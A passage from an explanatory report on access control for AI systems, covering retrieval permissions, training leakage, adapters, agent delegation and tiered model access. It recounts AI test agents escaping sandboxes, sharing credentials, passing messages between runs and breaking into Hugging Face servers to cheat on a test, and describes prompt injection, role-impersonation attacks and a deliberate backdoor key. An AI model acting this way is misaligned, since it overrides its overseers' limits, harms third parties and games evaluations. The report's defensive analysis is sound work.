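Deciding how long to keep records is more difficult. Google could find Ding's first uploads because it still had records from 19 months earlier. If it had deleted records after a year, it would have lost the records for nearly two-thirds of the copying period, and after six months, those for all the uploads to the first account. The laboratory could keep records of weight access and outgoing files for three years, and web browsing history for 30 days. In Europe it would have to justify the three years, but that should be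 easier than justifying keeping records of everything its staff do for that long.

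## Do permissions on data survive retrieval and training?

Suppose the laboratory gives its staff an AI assistant that answers questions from company files. Its account can read both the engineering documents and the payroll, because engineers and payroll staff both use it. Lena, a researcher who has no permission to open the payroll, asks what the inference engineers earn. The file server checks the assistant's permissions rather than hers, so it releases the figures, and the assistant tells her Mara's salary.

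The audit log shows a permitted program reading a file it was allowed to read. Lena got the payroll data indirectly, much as researchers read the weights through a training job, but she only had to ask a question. The payroll file had an access list, but the assistant's answer is new text without one.

### How a document reaches the assistant

Many such assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up relevant text for each question.

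1. **Split.** A program cuts every document into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words.
2. **Index.** A second model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores the vectors.
3. **Search.** The system turns Lena's question into a vector too, and the database finds the closest chunks, say the top five.
4. **Answer.** The system puts those chunks into the assistant's input with the question, and the assistant writes a reply.

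The index doesn't include a file's access list unless the indexing program copies it there along with the text. *Securing the Agent* (2026) ran a synthetic test without any permission check, in which several customers with very similar documents shared one index. Retrieval leaked another customer's text on 52 per cent of queries. The rate would be lower for most questions at a company whose departments write about different things. But a question about salaries most closely matches the payroll chunks, so Lena's question would leak payroll text nearly every time.

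### Where to put the permission check

The laboratory can filter before the search, so the database searches only the chunks Lena may read. Each chunk carries a label, such as "payroll staff", and the query includes her permissions. Some databases instead apply the filter during the search, as they move from one chunk to similar ones. In the test above, checking each chunk raised the share of useful results among the top five from 0.200 to 0.433, because other customers' text no longer took up places.

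Filtering after the search is easier to build. The database returns the closest chunks regardless of permissions, and a separate program removes the forbidden ones before the rest reach the assistant. According to *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (2026), this method is common in relational databases, such as PostgreSQL with its pgvector extension.

Filtering after retrieval can leave too few results. If the system fetches 20 chunks to keep five, it falls short whenever more than 15 are forbidden. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) gives the general rule that a system fetching *α* times as many chunks as it needs falls short when the forbidden share of them exceeds 1 − 1/*α*. The average share across queries matters less than the worst cases. Payroll chunks that Lena may not read might make up only 2 per cent of the laboratory's total, yet fill all 20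 places when she asks about salaries and push out a pay scale that every employee may read.

*Securing the Agent* reports a test in which filtering after the search never leaked data, but the share of the right chunks reaching the top five fell from 1.000 to 0.002 as the collection grew from 100 chunks to 50,000. Filtering inside the database avoided this loss.

The third option is a separate index for each group. A search of the engineering index can't return payroll text even if someone makes a mistake in a filter. But a document that several groups share must be copied into each group's index, and the number of indexes grows quickly if each combination of permissions needs its own.

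| Check | Leakage | Answer quality | Stale permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before or during the search | None if the labels are right | Good | Labels in the index may be out of date |
| After the search | None if the filter works, but forbidden text has already left the database | Can return too few results | Can use the file server's current permissions |
| Separate indexes | Least exposed to a faulty filter | Good within one index, harder across several | Moving a document means updating two indexes |

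*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that filtering after the search is not enough on its own. Its worked example filters by label during the search, checks the results again afterwards, and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate index. The laboratory could do the same, with payroll in its own index.

### When someone loses access

Labels in an index can go out of date, like the midnight copy of the vetting database that let Tom load the model. If the laboratory restricts a folder of 2,000 documents, each split into ten chunks, it has to rewrite 20,000 labels. Until it finishes, the assistant may still quote documents from the folder to people who can no longer open them.

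The laboratory can avoid most of this work by labelling chunks with groups instead of people. It then looks up Lena's groups each time she asks a question, so removing her from a group takes effect at her next search. Only a change to a document's permissions requires new labels. A final check of the five results against the file server would catch outdated labels.

If every check works, the assistant can't quote a forbidden chunk because it never receives one. This guarantee depends on how the system is built, not on how the model behaves. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) defines retrieval as correct when every passage added to a user's question comes from data that user may read. The assistant can still combine permitted facts. If Lena may see the inference team's total pay budget and its list of 15 members, she can get the average salary without any forbidden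 document.

### Why telling the model to keep a secret isn't enforcement

The laboratory might instead let the assistant see everything and instruct it never to discuss salaries with researchers. The model then receives the rule, the salaries and Lena's question as one body of text, and generates whatever reply its training makes likely. It will usually refuse. But if Lena claims to be the head of payroll checking a table for errors, it may reveal the salaries, and no enforcement point would stop them from reaching her.

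*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 11,000 questions for a company with five departments, then tried attacks in which a user claims someone else's role. Adding department rules to the prompt reduced the attacks' success rate from 89 to 92 per cent to 28 to 31 per cent. Answers to ordinary questions rarely contained restricted terms, so a test without attackers would have made the instructions look safe.

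An attacker can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 83 per cent. Larger and newer models may follow such rules better, but the laboratory would still be relying on a success rate it measured only against attacks it had thought of.

### Training removes the boundaries between files

Retrieval keeps documents separate until someone asks a question. Suppose the laboratory instead fine-tunes the assistant, training it further on all the company's files so that it can answer without searching. Training on each document slightly changes many of the same weights. Afterwards, no part of the model corresponds to the payroll file, so there is nothing to attach that file's access list to.

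Oualha (2025) explains in *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies, that language models memorise information more strongly the more often it appears in the training data, and sometimes memorise whole sequences word for word. Much of the payroll might never appear in the model's output, but the laboratory can't know in advance which parts will. It also can't easily withdraw a document later, because removing the document's influence exactly would normally mean retraining without it, which could take months for a large model.

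Permission to add a file to a training run is therefore close to permission to show it to everyone who uses the resulting model. At the laboratory, researchers can read training data and choose what their jobs train on, so a researcher with legitimate access to a customer's records could expose them to all 600 staff without copying a file. The laboratory should treat "train on" as a separate permission from "read", granted by the data's owner for a named model. It should also list the datasets behind each model, since otherwise nobody can work out who should be allowed to use each one.

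### The most restrictive label wins

A cautious answer to that last question comes from a model of military secrecy that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed in the 1970s. Every person, program and file has a label *L*, consisting of a level, such as "secret", and a set of categories, such as "personnel". One label is at least as restrictive as another, written ≥, if its level is at least as high and it includes all the other's categories. Two rules control how information flows.

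```
read:   s may read o   only if  L(s) ≥ L(o)
write:  s may write o  only if  L(o) ≥ L(s)
```

One rule stops people from reading above their clearance. Another stops a program that has access to secrets from writing them into a less restricted file. A training job reads documents and writes a model, so both rules apply to it.

```
L(job) ≥ L(dᵢ) for every i    and    L(M) ≥ L(job)
therefore  L(M) ≥ L(dᵢ) for every i
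```

The model's label must be at least as restrictive as the label of every document it learned from. The least restrictive label that meets this requirement combines the highest level among those documents with all of their categories. The program that answers questions reads the model and writes a reply, so every reply must have that label too, for the same reason.

Suppose the laboratory trains the assistant on engineering documents that 400 people may read, customer contracts that 60 may read, and a payroll that 12 may read. Only people with access to all three may use the assistant, which might leave three directors. With ten datasets, each open to a different random half of the 600 staff, the expected number of permitted users would be 600 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.6. Real permissions overlap more than that, but a single payroll file among a million documents still restricts the whole model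 to people who may read that file.

The rule is too strict for most replies, since an answer about a software fault probably contains nothing from the payroll. Military systems let trusted people lower a label after checking the contents, but if the 600 staff each asked 20 questions a day, checking the 12,000 answers at a minute each would take 200 hours of work each day.

The same rule is much less restrictive in retrieval. If the laboratory trains the shared model only on data that all its users may read, each answer needs to inherit labels only from the retrieved chunks used to produce it. Inherited labels also address a leak that search filters miss. When a payroll manager saves the assistant's summary of salaries in a shared folder, the summary should keep the payroll label instead of taking the folder's permissions.

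The laboratory could also train a separate model for each label, but Segal, Shabtai and Elovici warn in *DOMBA* that such models may not be very useful, because each learns from only a small part of the data.

### An adapter for each permission group

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves while the original weights stay fixed. In LoRA, a common design, the change to a large table of weights is the product of two narrow tables. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of width 64 has about 3 per cent as many numbers as the original table.

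Jayaraman and colleagues train one adapter for each security domain, a set of records that all require the same credentials. When a user asks a question, the system looks up which domains she can access and switches on only the matching adapters. Lena's questions would run through the shared model and the engineering adapter, while the payroll adapter stayed off.

They prove that each answer then depends only on the shared model and on data the user may read, so no wording of a question can bypass the permissions. The proof assumes that the system identifies the user's domains correctly and that nobody can tamper with them. The guarantee doesn't protect payroll data if someone puts the file in the engineering domain by mistake, or if the shared model has already learned the data.

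To check that the software worked as intended, they switched on one adapter and tested how well an auditor could distinguish that adapter's training records from records in other domains. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored 0.93 to 1.00 on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, where an algorithm had divided similar medical articles into artificial domains, scores ranged from 0.77 to 1.00. These scores measure separation between domains and aren't leakage rates.

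The method works less well for people with several permissions. Adapters interfere with each other when several are active, and merging them into one also reduces quality. Training a new adapter for each combination of domains works best, but ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations. Jayaraman and colleagues expect organisations to need far fewer, though they concede that their approach doesn't support deep hierarchies with arbitrary overlaps.

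Dividing the data can also reduce accuracy. A single adapter trained on all the data answered 17 per cent of new questions from a ten-domain factual quiz exactly right, compared with 2 per cent for the separate adapters. The difference was much smaller on most of the other datasets.

In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) later tried to improve merging with a more elaborate way of averaging adapters, but found no consistent benefit over simple averaging. Their merged adapters had separation scores of about 0.61. They treat any score above 0.5 as a privacy weakness, whereas Jayaraman and colleagues want high scores. A high score is good evidence that the adapter didn't learn another group's data, but it also means that someone may be able to work out whether a particular record was in the adapter's training set, which matters if even authorised users shouldn't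 know that.

### Keys and steering inside a shared model

*SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps all the knowledge in one model and controls access with a secret key, a string of ten random tokens. Training teaches the model to prefer a full answer to a protected question when the key is present and a refusal when it is absent. This is a deliberate backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour.

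They tested three models on medical questions and on facts about invented authors, a tenth of whom were protected. The models correctly answered or refused 99.7 to 100 per cent of the time on the medical questions, and 94.75 to 98.13 per cent of the time on the facts about authors.

The second result is worse than it looks, because the models were supposed to answer most of the questions. The published scores are consistent with a test of 4,400 questions, 400 of which the models should have refused. If so, the three models answered about 69, 5 and 43 of those 400 without the key, which are leakage rates of 17, 1 and 11 per cent. The same calculation gives a leakage rate of less than 1 per cent for the medical test.

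Liu and colleagues also tried random wrong keys and report that the models refused every protected question. That is hard to reconcile with the leaks above, unless a wrong key makes a model more cautious than no key. Guessing the key was unlikely to work anyway, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ keys of that length. An attacker would more likely look for a phrasing that gets an answer without a key. The design has only two levels of access and one fixed key, so the laboratory couldn't revoke one person's access without changing the key for everyone.

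More recent work changes the model's internal calculations while it answers. Zhang and colleagues found that the same question produces recognisably different patterns of internal activity under different permissions. Their system records the average pattern for each department. If Lena's question produces a pattern close to her department's, the model answers normally. If the pattern is very far from it, the system refuses. If it is in between, the system shifts the activity towards her department's pattern and away from the others. This reduced the success rate of role-impersonation attacks to 8 to 10 per cent and made answers 10 to 25 per cent slower. *Permit* (2026) also changes a model's internal representations.

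The tests below used different attacks and data, so the figures can't rank the methods precisely.

| Method | Result | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 28–31% of role-impersonation attacks succeeded | Statistical |
| Steering internal activity | 8–10% of the same attacks succeeded | Statistical |
| Secret key | From 0 to about 17% of protected questions answered without the key | Statistical |
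| Separate adapters | Separation of 0.93–1.00 on four of five datasets | Structural, if domains and user permissions are right |
| Filtered retrieval | No leaks in a synthetic test | Structural, if labels and filter are right |

A statistical control may be good enough to keep the assistant from mentioning rumours of a reorganisation unprompted. The laboratory needs a structural control for salaries, customer records or anything else an employee might try hard to get. Retrieval suits the payroll best, because the figures change every month and an adapter would need retraining each time. An adapter makes more sense for a large, stable body of knowledge that one group uses constantly, such as the chip team's design documents.

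Adapters also protect the data better if someone copies the model. The payroll adapter is a separate file, so the laboratory can encrypt it with a separate key and give it a separate access list. A researcher who needs the shared weights can then have them without the salaries. With a secret key or steering, the salaries are in the shared weights, and anyone who holds a copy can switch off the steering or train the refusals away.

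## How should access be granted to AI agents?

The assistant that told Lena what Mara earns could only answer questions. An AI agent can also run commands, edit code and call other programs until it finishes a task. If the laboratory gives an agent more access than the person it works for, that person can use the agent to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves. If the laboratory gives the agent the same access as that person, anyone who can plant text where the agent will read it may be able to use that access too.

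### Neither a colleague nor a fixed program

*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional access systems are designed for two kinds of principal: people, who log in and make their own decisions, and programs, which follow instructions that engineers can review and test in advance.

An agent chooses its own steps, and may choose different ones if given the same request again. Attestation can prove which model and software a machine is running, but the agent's next action also depends on the text it has just read. Some of that text comes from web pages, error logs and other people's messages. In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in such text and the agent follows them.

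Agents also act too fast for a person to check each step. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the log of the attackers' actions held more than 17,000 events. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each event would need about 47 hours to read the log. Agents can also start other agents, so the laboratory may have principals that no administrator has registered.

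### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in 1988 with the example of a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. The same directory held the billing records. Users could choose the file where the compiler wrote its debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records.

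Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. It has rights of its own, acts on requests from someone with fewer rights, and uses the wrong rights for the request. He proposed capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that form a row of the access matrix. The user would have to give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler would write with that ticket instead of its own permission.

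This is harder with an agent because a language model receives its user's request and a stranger's web page as one body of text, whereas the compiler received the file name separately from its own instructions. A delegated ticket also carries rights that the stranger lacks, so an agent can still misuse it. The laboratory can limit the damage by giving the agent few rights that would cause harm if misused.

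### Three ways to let an agent repair a training job

Suppose run 42 crashes while Mara is on call, and she asks an agent to find the fault, propose a fix and test it. She is already working on another problem, and a colleague has approved her for four hours of access to the production model for that work.

The crash log includes text from the web document that the job was processing when it failed. Someone has planted a sentence in that document telling any AI that reads it to send the most valuable files it can find to an outside address. The table covers the case in which the agent obeys.

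| | Mara's own session | A standing agent account | A delegated credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights it can open | the production model, until her four hours end | all 20 checkpoints | none |
| Code it can change | everything Mara can change | the code of any training job | none, but it can propose a change to run 42 |
| Route to the outside | Mara's email and web access | whatever the account needs for any repair | none |
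| When access ends | when she logs out | never, unless someone removes it | after one hour |
| Name in the audit log | Mara | the agent | both |

In the first arrangement, the second person's approval covers the agent too, although that person approved only Mara. An egress limit of 1 megabit per second would let out about 1.8 gigabytes in four hours, which is less than a thousandth of the model but enough for source code and passwords. In the log, Mara would appear to have sent them.

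With a standing account, the agent can't reach Mara's email or the production model. But the account needs enough access for any repair, so it accumulates permissions that most repairs don't use. The agent can also become a confused deputy, as the assistant did for Lena, if a researcher who isn't allowed to open checkpoints asks it to inspect one.

The delegated credential lets the agent read run 42's logs and code, propose one change and run tests on sample data. The planted instruction fails because the agent can't open any weights or contact the outside address. The agent could still hide a harmful step in its proposed change. If a second engineer approves the change, it will run with the training job's access to the weights, so that engineer has to review it as carefully as a stranger's code.

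This arrangement takes more work because someone has to decide in advance what a repair requires, and will sometimes guess wrong. If the fault turns out to be in a checkpoint, the agent must ask for more access, and Mara may get into the habit of approving these requests.

Recording the person's name alongside the agent's also matters when the person is at fault. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* raises the possibility that a malicious insider hijacks a well-behaved AI to hand its weights to a foreign government. If the log showed only the agent, the insider could blame a malfunction.

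### A check before each tool call

An agent acts by calling tools, such as a job scheduler or a code repository. The model writes a request, and ordinary software carries it out. The laboratory can therefore put an enforcement point between the model and that software, where no prompt can change the rules. If the enforcement point also holds the credential, the model never receives it and can't leak it.

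Malik and colleagues, all at Microsoft, describe an access control system for agents that manage network equipment. Each request includes the identity of the person who delegated the task, the identity of the agent, and details of the situation, such as the fault being repaired. The agent gets only the permissions that all three allow.

```
allowed = rights(Mara) ∩ rights(repair agent) ∩ rights(this task)
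```

The system then checks the request at five levels, any of which can refuse it. In the laboratory they might work like this:

- **Platform:** Mara and the agent belong to groups that may use the cluster.
- **Tool:** The agent may use the job scheduler but not the checkpoint store.
- **Function:** It may start a test but not delete a job.
- **Parameter:** The test must be for run 42 and use sample data.
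- **Context:** The fault must still be open, and the agent may run at most three tests.

Microsoft's agents can't directly change the core platform or the network devices. They also can't start the process by which several people approve a high-risk change. They can ask for a playbook, a fixed series of steps that engineers have reviewed and tested. This resembles Ferraiolo and Kuhn's example of a bank teller who had permission to run one deposit program.

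Microsoft ran the system for eight months with more than 20 agents and reports no unauthorised changes. The system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. It wrongly refused 0.3 per cent of legitimate operations, or one or two a day at 450 daily agent operations. Checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average.

Production use is a more realistic test than most proposals get, but the figures are the company's own, and the paper doesn't describe anyone attacking the agents with planted instructions. "Unauthorised" also excludes harmful changes that the rules allowed. The paper reports that agents regularly tried to use tools outside their permitted set because they had hallucinated abilities, which is a good reason to refuse requests by default.

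Malik and colleagues concede that the person who delegates a task must have an active session, so an agent may be unable to handle a fault at night. Their rules also don't fully cover cases where one agent acts on another's output.

### Rights that shrink at each delegation

If the repair agent starts a helper to search the code, the helper's rights should be a subset of the repair agent's, and its credential should expire no later than the repair agent's. If Mara cancels the task, both should lose access.

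```
rights(helper) ⊆ rights(repair agent) ⊆ rights(Mara)
expiry(helper) ≤ expiry(repair agent)
```

Some of the technology for this already exists. OAuth, a widely used standard for letting one program act for a person, has an extension called token exchange that can represent either impersonation, in which the token identifies only Mara, or delegation, in which it identifies both Mara and the agent. Official guidance specific to agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, NIST published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The paper set no requirements but invited comments on how existing standards could apply.

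If an agent can have many helpers, the laboratory has to limit what the agent and its helpers can do in total, as well as what each credential allows. If the repair agent may read 1 gigabyte and starts 50 helpers with the same limit, the helpers can together read 50 gigabytes. One helper could also read a confidential file and pass the contents to another that may publish but may not read the file itself.

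### Resources that an agent acquires

*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) extends this idea to things an agent obtains while it works, such as rented machines, accounts and credentials. Suppose an agent is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated machine with read-only access. The payment is correct and the provider delivers, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential and internet access. The agent then has far more power than anyone meant to give it, even though every check on the purchase succeeded.

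Budget limits also fail when the resource is free. An agent whose task allows one worker could enrol four free ones under four account names. A refund can return the money without revoking the credential.

Zhu and Wang's system separates buying a resource from being allowed to use it.

1. The agent proposes the purchase.
2. The system reserves the money or other resources it needs.
3. A broker, a program between the agent and the provider, sends the order.
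4. Whatever comes back goes into quarantine, where the agent can't use it.
5. The system asks the provider what the resource can really do. If the answer is missing or unclear, the resource stays in quarantine.
6. The system checks those powers against the task's limits, together with everything the agent and its descendants already hold. If they fit, the agent receives a handle that works only through the broker, and never the credential itself.

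Amazon and Google already make a narrower version of this check by requiring a separate permission to attach a powerful identity to a new machine.

Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties, including that an agent can't gain authority by splitting a purchase into smaller ones. They avoid Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's undecidability result by covering only registered kinds of resource and assuming that every purchase and every later use goes through the broker.

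In tests, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In another test, which used real container software to start programs in isolated environments, none of 16 unsafe sequences started a container without authorisation. Because these cases were scripted, they are good evidence that the software follows its rules but weak evidence that it could withstand an agent trying to bypass the broker. Zhu and Wang also compared their requirements with 32 items from five existing sources. No single item supplied all the information the final check needs, so a laboratory would have to combine several.

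### Authority that follows a trust score

Another proposal changes an agent's authority while the agent works. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) calculates a score from three numbers between 0 and 1.

```
score = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk
```

The score corresponds to one of six levels of authority, with thresholds at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80. The policy raises an agent by one level only after three consecutive scores are at least 0.05 above the next threshold. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in one step, the policy immediately cuts the agent's authority to the level that matches the new score.

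An agent with trust of 0.7, stability of 0.8 and risk of 0.2 scores 0.55, which puts it at level 3. If its score suddenly falls to 0.25, it drops to level 1. But if the score falls to 0.25 in ten steps of 0.03, the agent stays at level 3, because no single drop was large enough to lower its level.

Shihab and colleagues tested the policy on 100 simulated histories, each with a bad period of 20 steps. When the score fell suddenly, agents had too much authority for an average of 0.8 steps. When the same decline took 5 to 20 steps, they had too much authority for 15.9 to 18.9 steps. A simpler policy, which requires three readings before raising or lowering authority, left agents with too much for about 10 steps in both cases. The paper doesn't test an obvious fix, which is to add a rule that lowers authority whenever the score stays below a threshold.

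The simulation involved no real agents, and its six levels had no permissions attached. It also generated the trust scores, which a laboratory would have to find a way to measure. A laboratory shouldn't rely on such a score to protect the weights, because an agent that follows a planted instruction may look normal until it misuses its access.

### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the break-in at Hugging Face came from a test of how well OpenAI's models could find and exploit software flaws, with some safeguards switched off. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without internet access.

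OpenAI's agents could contact an internal service that supplied software packages and could download them from the internet. Many workloads used the same credential for this service. In May, agents in earlier training runs used the credential to leave files for one another, without exploiting any flaw. This let runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate exchange information.

Agents then found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet through the package service. The service had become a confused deputy, though OpenAI doesn't use the term: it had internet access for one purpose and used it on behalf of agents that had none.

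In late June, agents gained administrator rights over the service, and on 4 July their activity caused it to fail. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads, tightened access and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had regained internet access and had a new way to exchange messages, through a part of the service that accepted requests without a login.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials on the public internet, all with write access to the site, and shared them with other agents. The agents used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its production servers. They found more credentials there, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several clusters.

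Hugging Face concluded in its timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), that the agents were trying to cheat on the test, and OpenAI reached the same conclusion. The agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host the solutions.

The two companies' findings support each other on who was responsible. OpenAI recovered credentials that its agents had taken, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices over six days. These outside investigators were studying the agents' behaviour, so the details about permissions still come mainly from the companies.

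### Which access controls would have mattered?

The table is a judgement based on those accounts.

| Control | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| A separate read-only credential for each run | Would probably have prevented the first exchange of files, but not the later one, which needed no login |
| A short list of sites the package service may contact, enforced by a separate firewall | Would probably have helped most, because it could hold even after agents took over the service |
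| Expiry dates on user credentials | Would have made the 14 exposed credentials useless if they had already expired |
| Narrow permissions for each server | Would have slowed the spread inside Hugging Face |
| Both the agent's and an engineer's name on each credential | Would have made the source easier to trace, without stopping the agents |
| Rules about which tools an agent may call | Would have done little, because the test deliberately gave agents a general command line |

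Direct evidence supports two of these rows. OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet from its sandbox, so the agent went through the package service instead. At Hugging Face, an agent obtained a server's temporary credential and could read information about that server, but it could not list more of the cluster or open its stored secrets. Other agents got further with other credentials.

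Better rules inside the package service would not have been enough, because agents exploited flaws in the software that enforced its permissions. They later took the key the service used to sign administrator credentials. With that key they could create new credentials, so deleting the old accounts wouldn't have kept them out. Zhu and Wang's quarantine has a similar weakness. It could have held back the 14 credentials only if the agents had no way to use them except through the broker.

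OpenAI responded with several independent controls. It now runs high-risk code in isolated virtual machines and restricts their network access both at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. It also found that adding the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. But this is a statistical control, like the instruction to keep salaries secret, so a company that runs thousands of agents should still expect some to break the rules.

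The permission to stop an agent also mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and the staff on call traced the activity to the test but advised that it didn't need to stop. A different team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how significant that was. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

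## How do developers decide which customers may use a restricted model?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test for which OpenAI had switched off some of their safeguards. Some customers now get models with fewer safeguards too, often for good reason. A company that defends hospitals may want a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and write code that exploits it, to prove that the flaw matters, but a criminal would make almost the same request.

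In the laboratory's access matrix, customers have a single permission, "query". It doesn't give them access to the weights, but it also doesn't limit what they can ask the model to do. Developers therefore divide it into tiers, mostly using classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous. The public gets the model with every classifier on, and approved customers are exempt from some.

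### From application to withdrawal

Suppose Ines runs a four-person company in Lisbon that tests hospitals' computer systems with the hospitals' permission. She wants to use the laboratory's model without its cybersecurity classifier. The laboratory's procedure is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as updated in October 2026.

1. Ines proves her identity and shows that her company exists. If she uses the model through a cloud provider, she also runs a command in her cloud account to prove that she controls it.
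2. She declares that the company has the security controls her tier requires.
3. She describes the work she wants the model for.
4. The laboratory approves a tier, and Ines chooses which of her colleagues may use it.
5. The laboratory keeps the company's requests and answers for a limited time. Software checks them for misuse, and staff review what it flags.
6. If the company breaks the rules, the laboratory narrows or withdraws the exemption.

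Step 2 matters because anyone who steals Ines's credentials also gets her exemption. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) lists abuse of such exemptions as a possible but unlikely route to misuse. Anthropic hired outside firms to watch for black markets in leaked API keys from exempted organisations. Under the 2026 rules, customers in its Defense Access tier must stop using API keys by 15 December and adopt a login method that resists phishing. Until then, their keys expire every seven days.

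Ines's declaration is only her word, so a criminal could invent a security company and make the same one. That might be easier than getting past the classifiers. In Anthropic's public test of earlier classifiers, only four people got answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons, taking about 50 hours each on average. If fooling the laboratory's identity check takes less effort, attackers will apply for exemptions instead.

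### One model under two names

In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had strong classifiers and was open to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 lacked the cybersecurity classifiers and went to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defenders of important software. When a Fable user's request triggers a classifier for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Fable's answers), an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, replies instead and the user is notified.

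Exemptions cover one field at a time. Anthropic planned to let some biologists use the model with the biology and chemistry classifiers off but the cybersecurity ones still on.

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners mainly by how much harm an attack on their software could do. It estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Each partner also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that about 40 organisations had access to an earlier version in April 2026. Anthropic later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries.

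The October programme is open to more applicants and has three tiers. Anthropic considers what work an organisation does and whether Anthropic can confirm the organisation's identity. It also considers the organisation's legal environment, including the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over access. It is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. For the highest tier, Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation in depth with the US government.

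Ines could apply to this programme, but the ordinary exemption covers only her own company's systems. To test a hospital's systems, she would need separate approval for a "managed service", in which her staff run the model and the hospital receives only the finished report.

Fable and Mythos are the same model, so only the safeguards keep the public from using the abilities Anthropic reserves for approved customers. More than 1,000 hours of outside testing found no universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a whole field, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. The classifiers are a statistical control, like the instruction to keep salaries secret but much stronger, whereas refusing someone a login to Mythos is a structural control. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* shows that the company was still releasing one model under both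 names later in 2026.

### OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Fortune (2026) reported that only a handful of partners would get the model's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI controls this access through two tiers of approval in Daybreak, its set of cybersecurity products. Daybreak Blue is for routine defence, such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments, and only organisations can apply. The effect of each approval depends on the model.

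| Model | No approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | standard safeguards | fewer refusals | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | standard safeguards | standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | standard safeguards | standard safeguards | fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | no access | no access | fewer refusals, with a further approval |

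Approval isn't enough to reduce the refusals. The decision for each request looks roughly like this:

```
fewer refusals  ⇔  the organisation has approval for the tier
                   and its administrator has enabled this user or project
                   and Daybreak is on for this request
                   and the tier covers this model
```

The exemption is off by default, so customers can leave it inactive until they need it, as engineers can with a powerful role. OpenAI decides which organisations qualify, and each organisation uses its own roles to decide which of its employees qualify. For GPT-6 Cyber, API requests must also come from an approved network address.

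OpenAI lets approved users test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation. Ines could therefore test a hospital's systems, but she couldn't let the hospital use her access.

The deciding attributes differ between the schemes. The first row comes from the protections that Anthropic announced in May 2025.

| Scheme | What decides |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's exemptions, 2025 | An existing relationship, legitimacy, basic security, and a record of following the usage policy |
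| Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing | The harm an attack on the partner's software could do, and its security |
| Anthropic's verification programme, October 2026 | The type of work, confirmed identity, legal environment, final customers, and security |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Identity and trust, risk, intended use, ability to improve others' security, and the user's role in the organisation |

### The order on foreign nationals

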